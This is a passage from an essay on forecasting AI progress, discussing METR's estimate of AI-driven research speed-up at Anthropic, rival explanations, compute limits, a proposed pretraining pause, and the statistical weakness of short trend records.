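Unlike the atmosphere, AI already helps to build its successors. Lifland and colleagues report METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI causes perhaps 80% of the increase. They interpret this as a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, they had estimated a less than 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November, even with their most aggressive model.

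The estimate is hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative because Anthropic removed it, and METR writes that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

One rival explanation is that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. In a late-2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist points out that each company's rate of progress roughly doubled only once, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's speed-up, so they may not explain Anthropic's either. The speed-up need not continue if nostalgebraist is right, but it could grow if METR is.

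Self-improving research would also change the role of compute. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) argues that the roughly twofold speed-up rules out the strongest version of the claim that compute limits research, because AI labor produced the speed-up without hitting that limit. But Davidson thinks compute could still become the limit later. The link between compute and capability may therefore weaken at first and then strengthen, which no formula fitted to past data would show.

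AI companies also react to forecasts. Lifland and colleagues published theirs partly to argue for a pause, but they assumed that no substantial deliberate slowdown would occur. If companies believe the forecast and slow down substantially in response, it will be wrong.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that labs agree not to pass certain levels of pretraining performance until they can understand and monitor AI better. Under such a limit, compute could keep growing while capability grew more slowly. Lorica notes that labs would also have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning. Larsen, Lifland and Westover warn in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026) that unused algorithmic improvements would build up during the limit and could cause very fast growth once it ended. A compute forecast could therefore be correct every year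 and still predict capability poorly.

AI also has only one history to test against, whereas forecasters can test an El Niño model on dozens of past winters and rerun the same winter with different ocean conditions. The time-horizon record covers about seven years. With seven yearly values, a correlation between growth in compute and growth in capability would have to exceed 0.75 to be significant at the usual 5% level, compared with 0.42 for 22 winters. For five-year forecasts, the record contains only one complete, non-overlapping period.

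This problem also affects attempts to detect changes in the trend. In tests on simulated data, Ho and colleagues' method often detected a doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months. But it also falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time when the simulated progress was steady.
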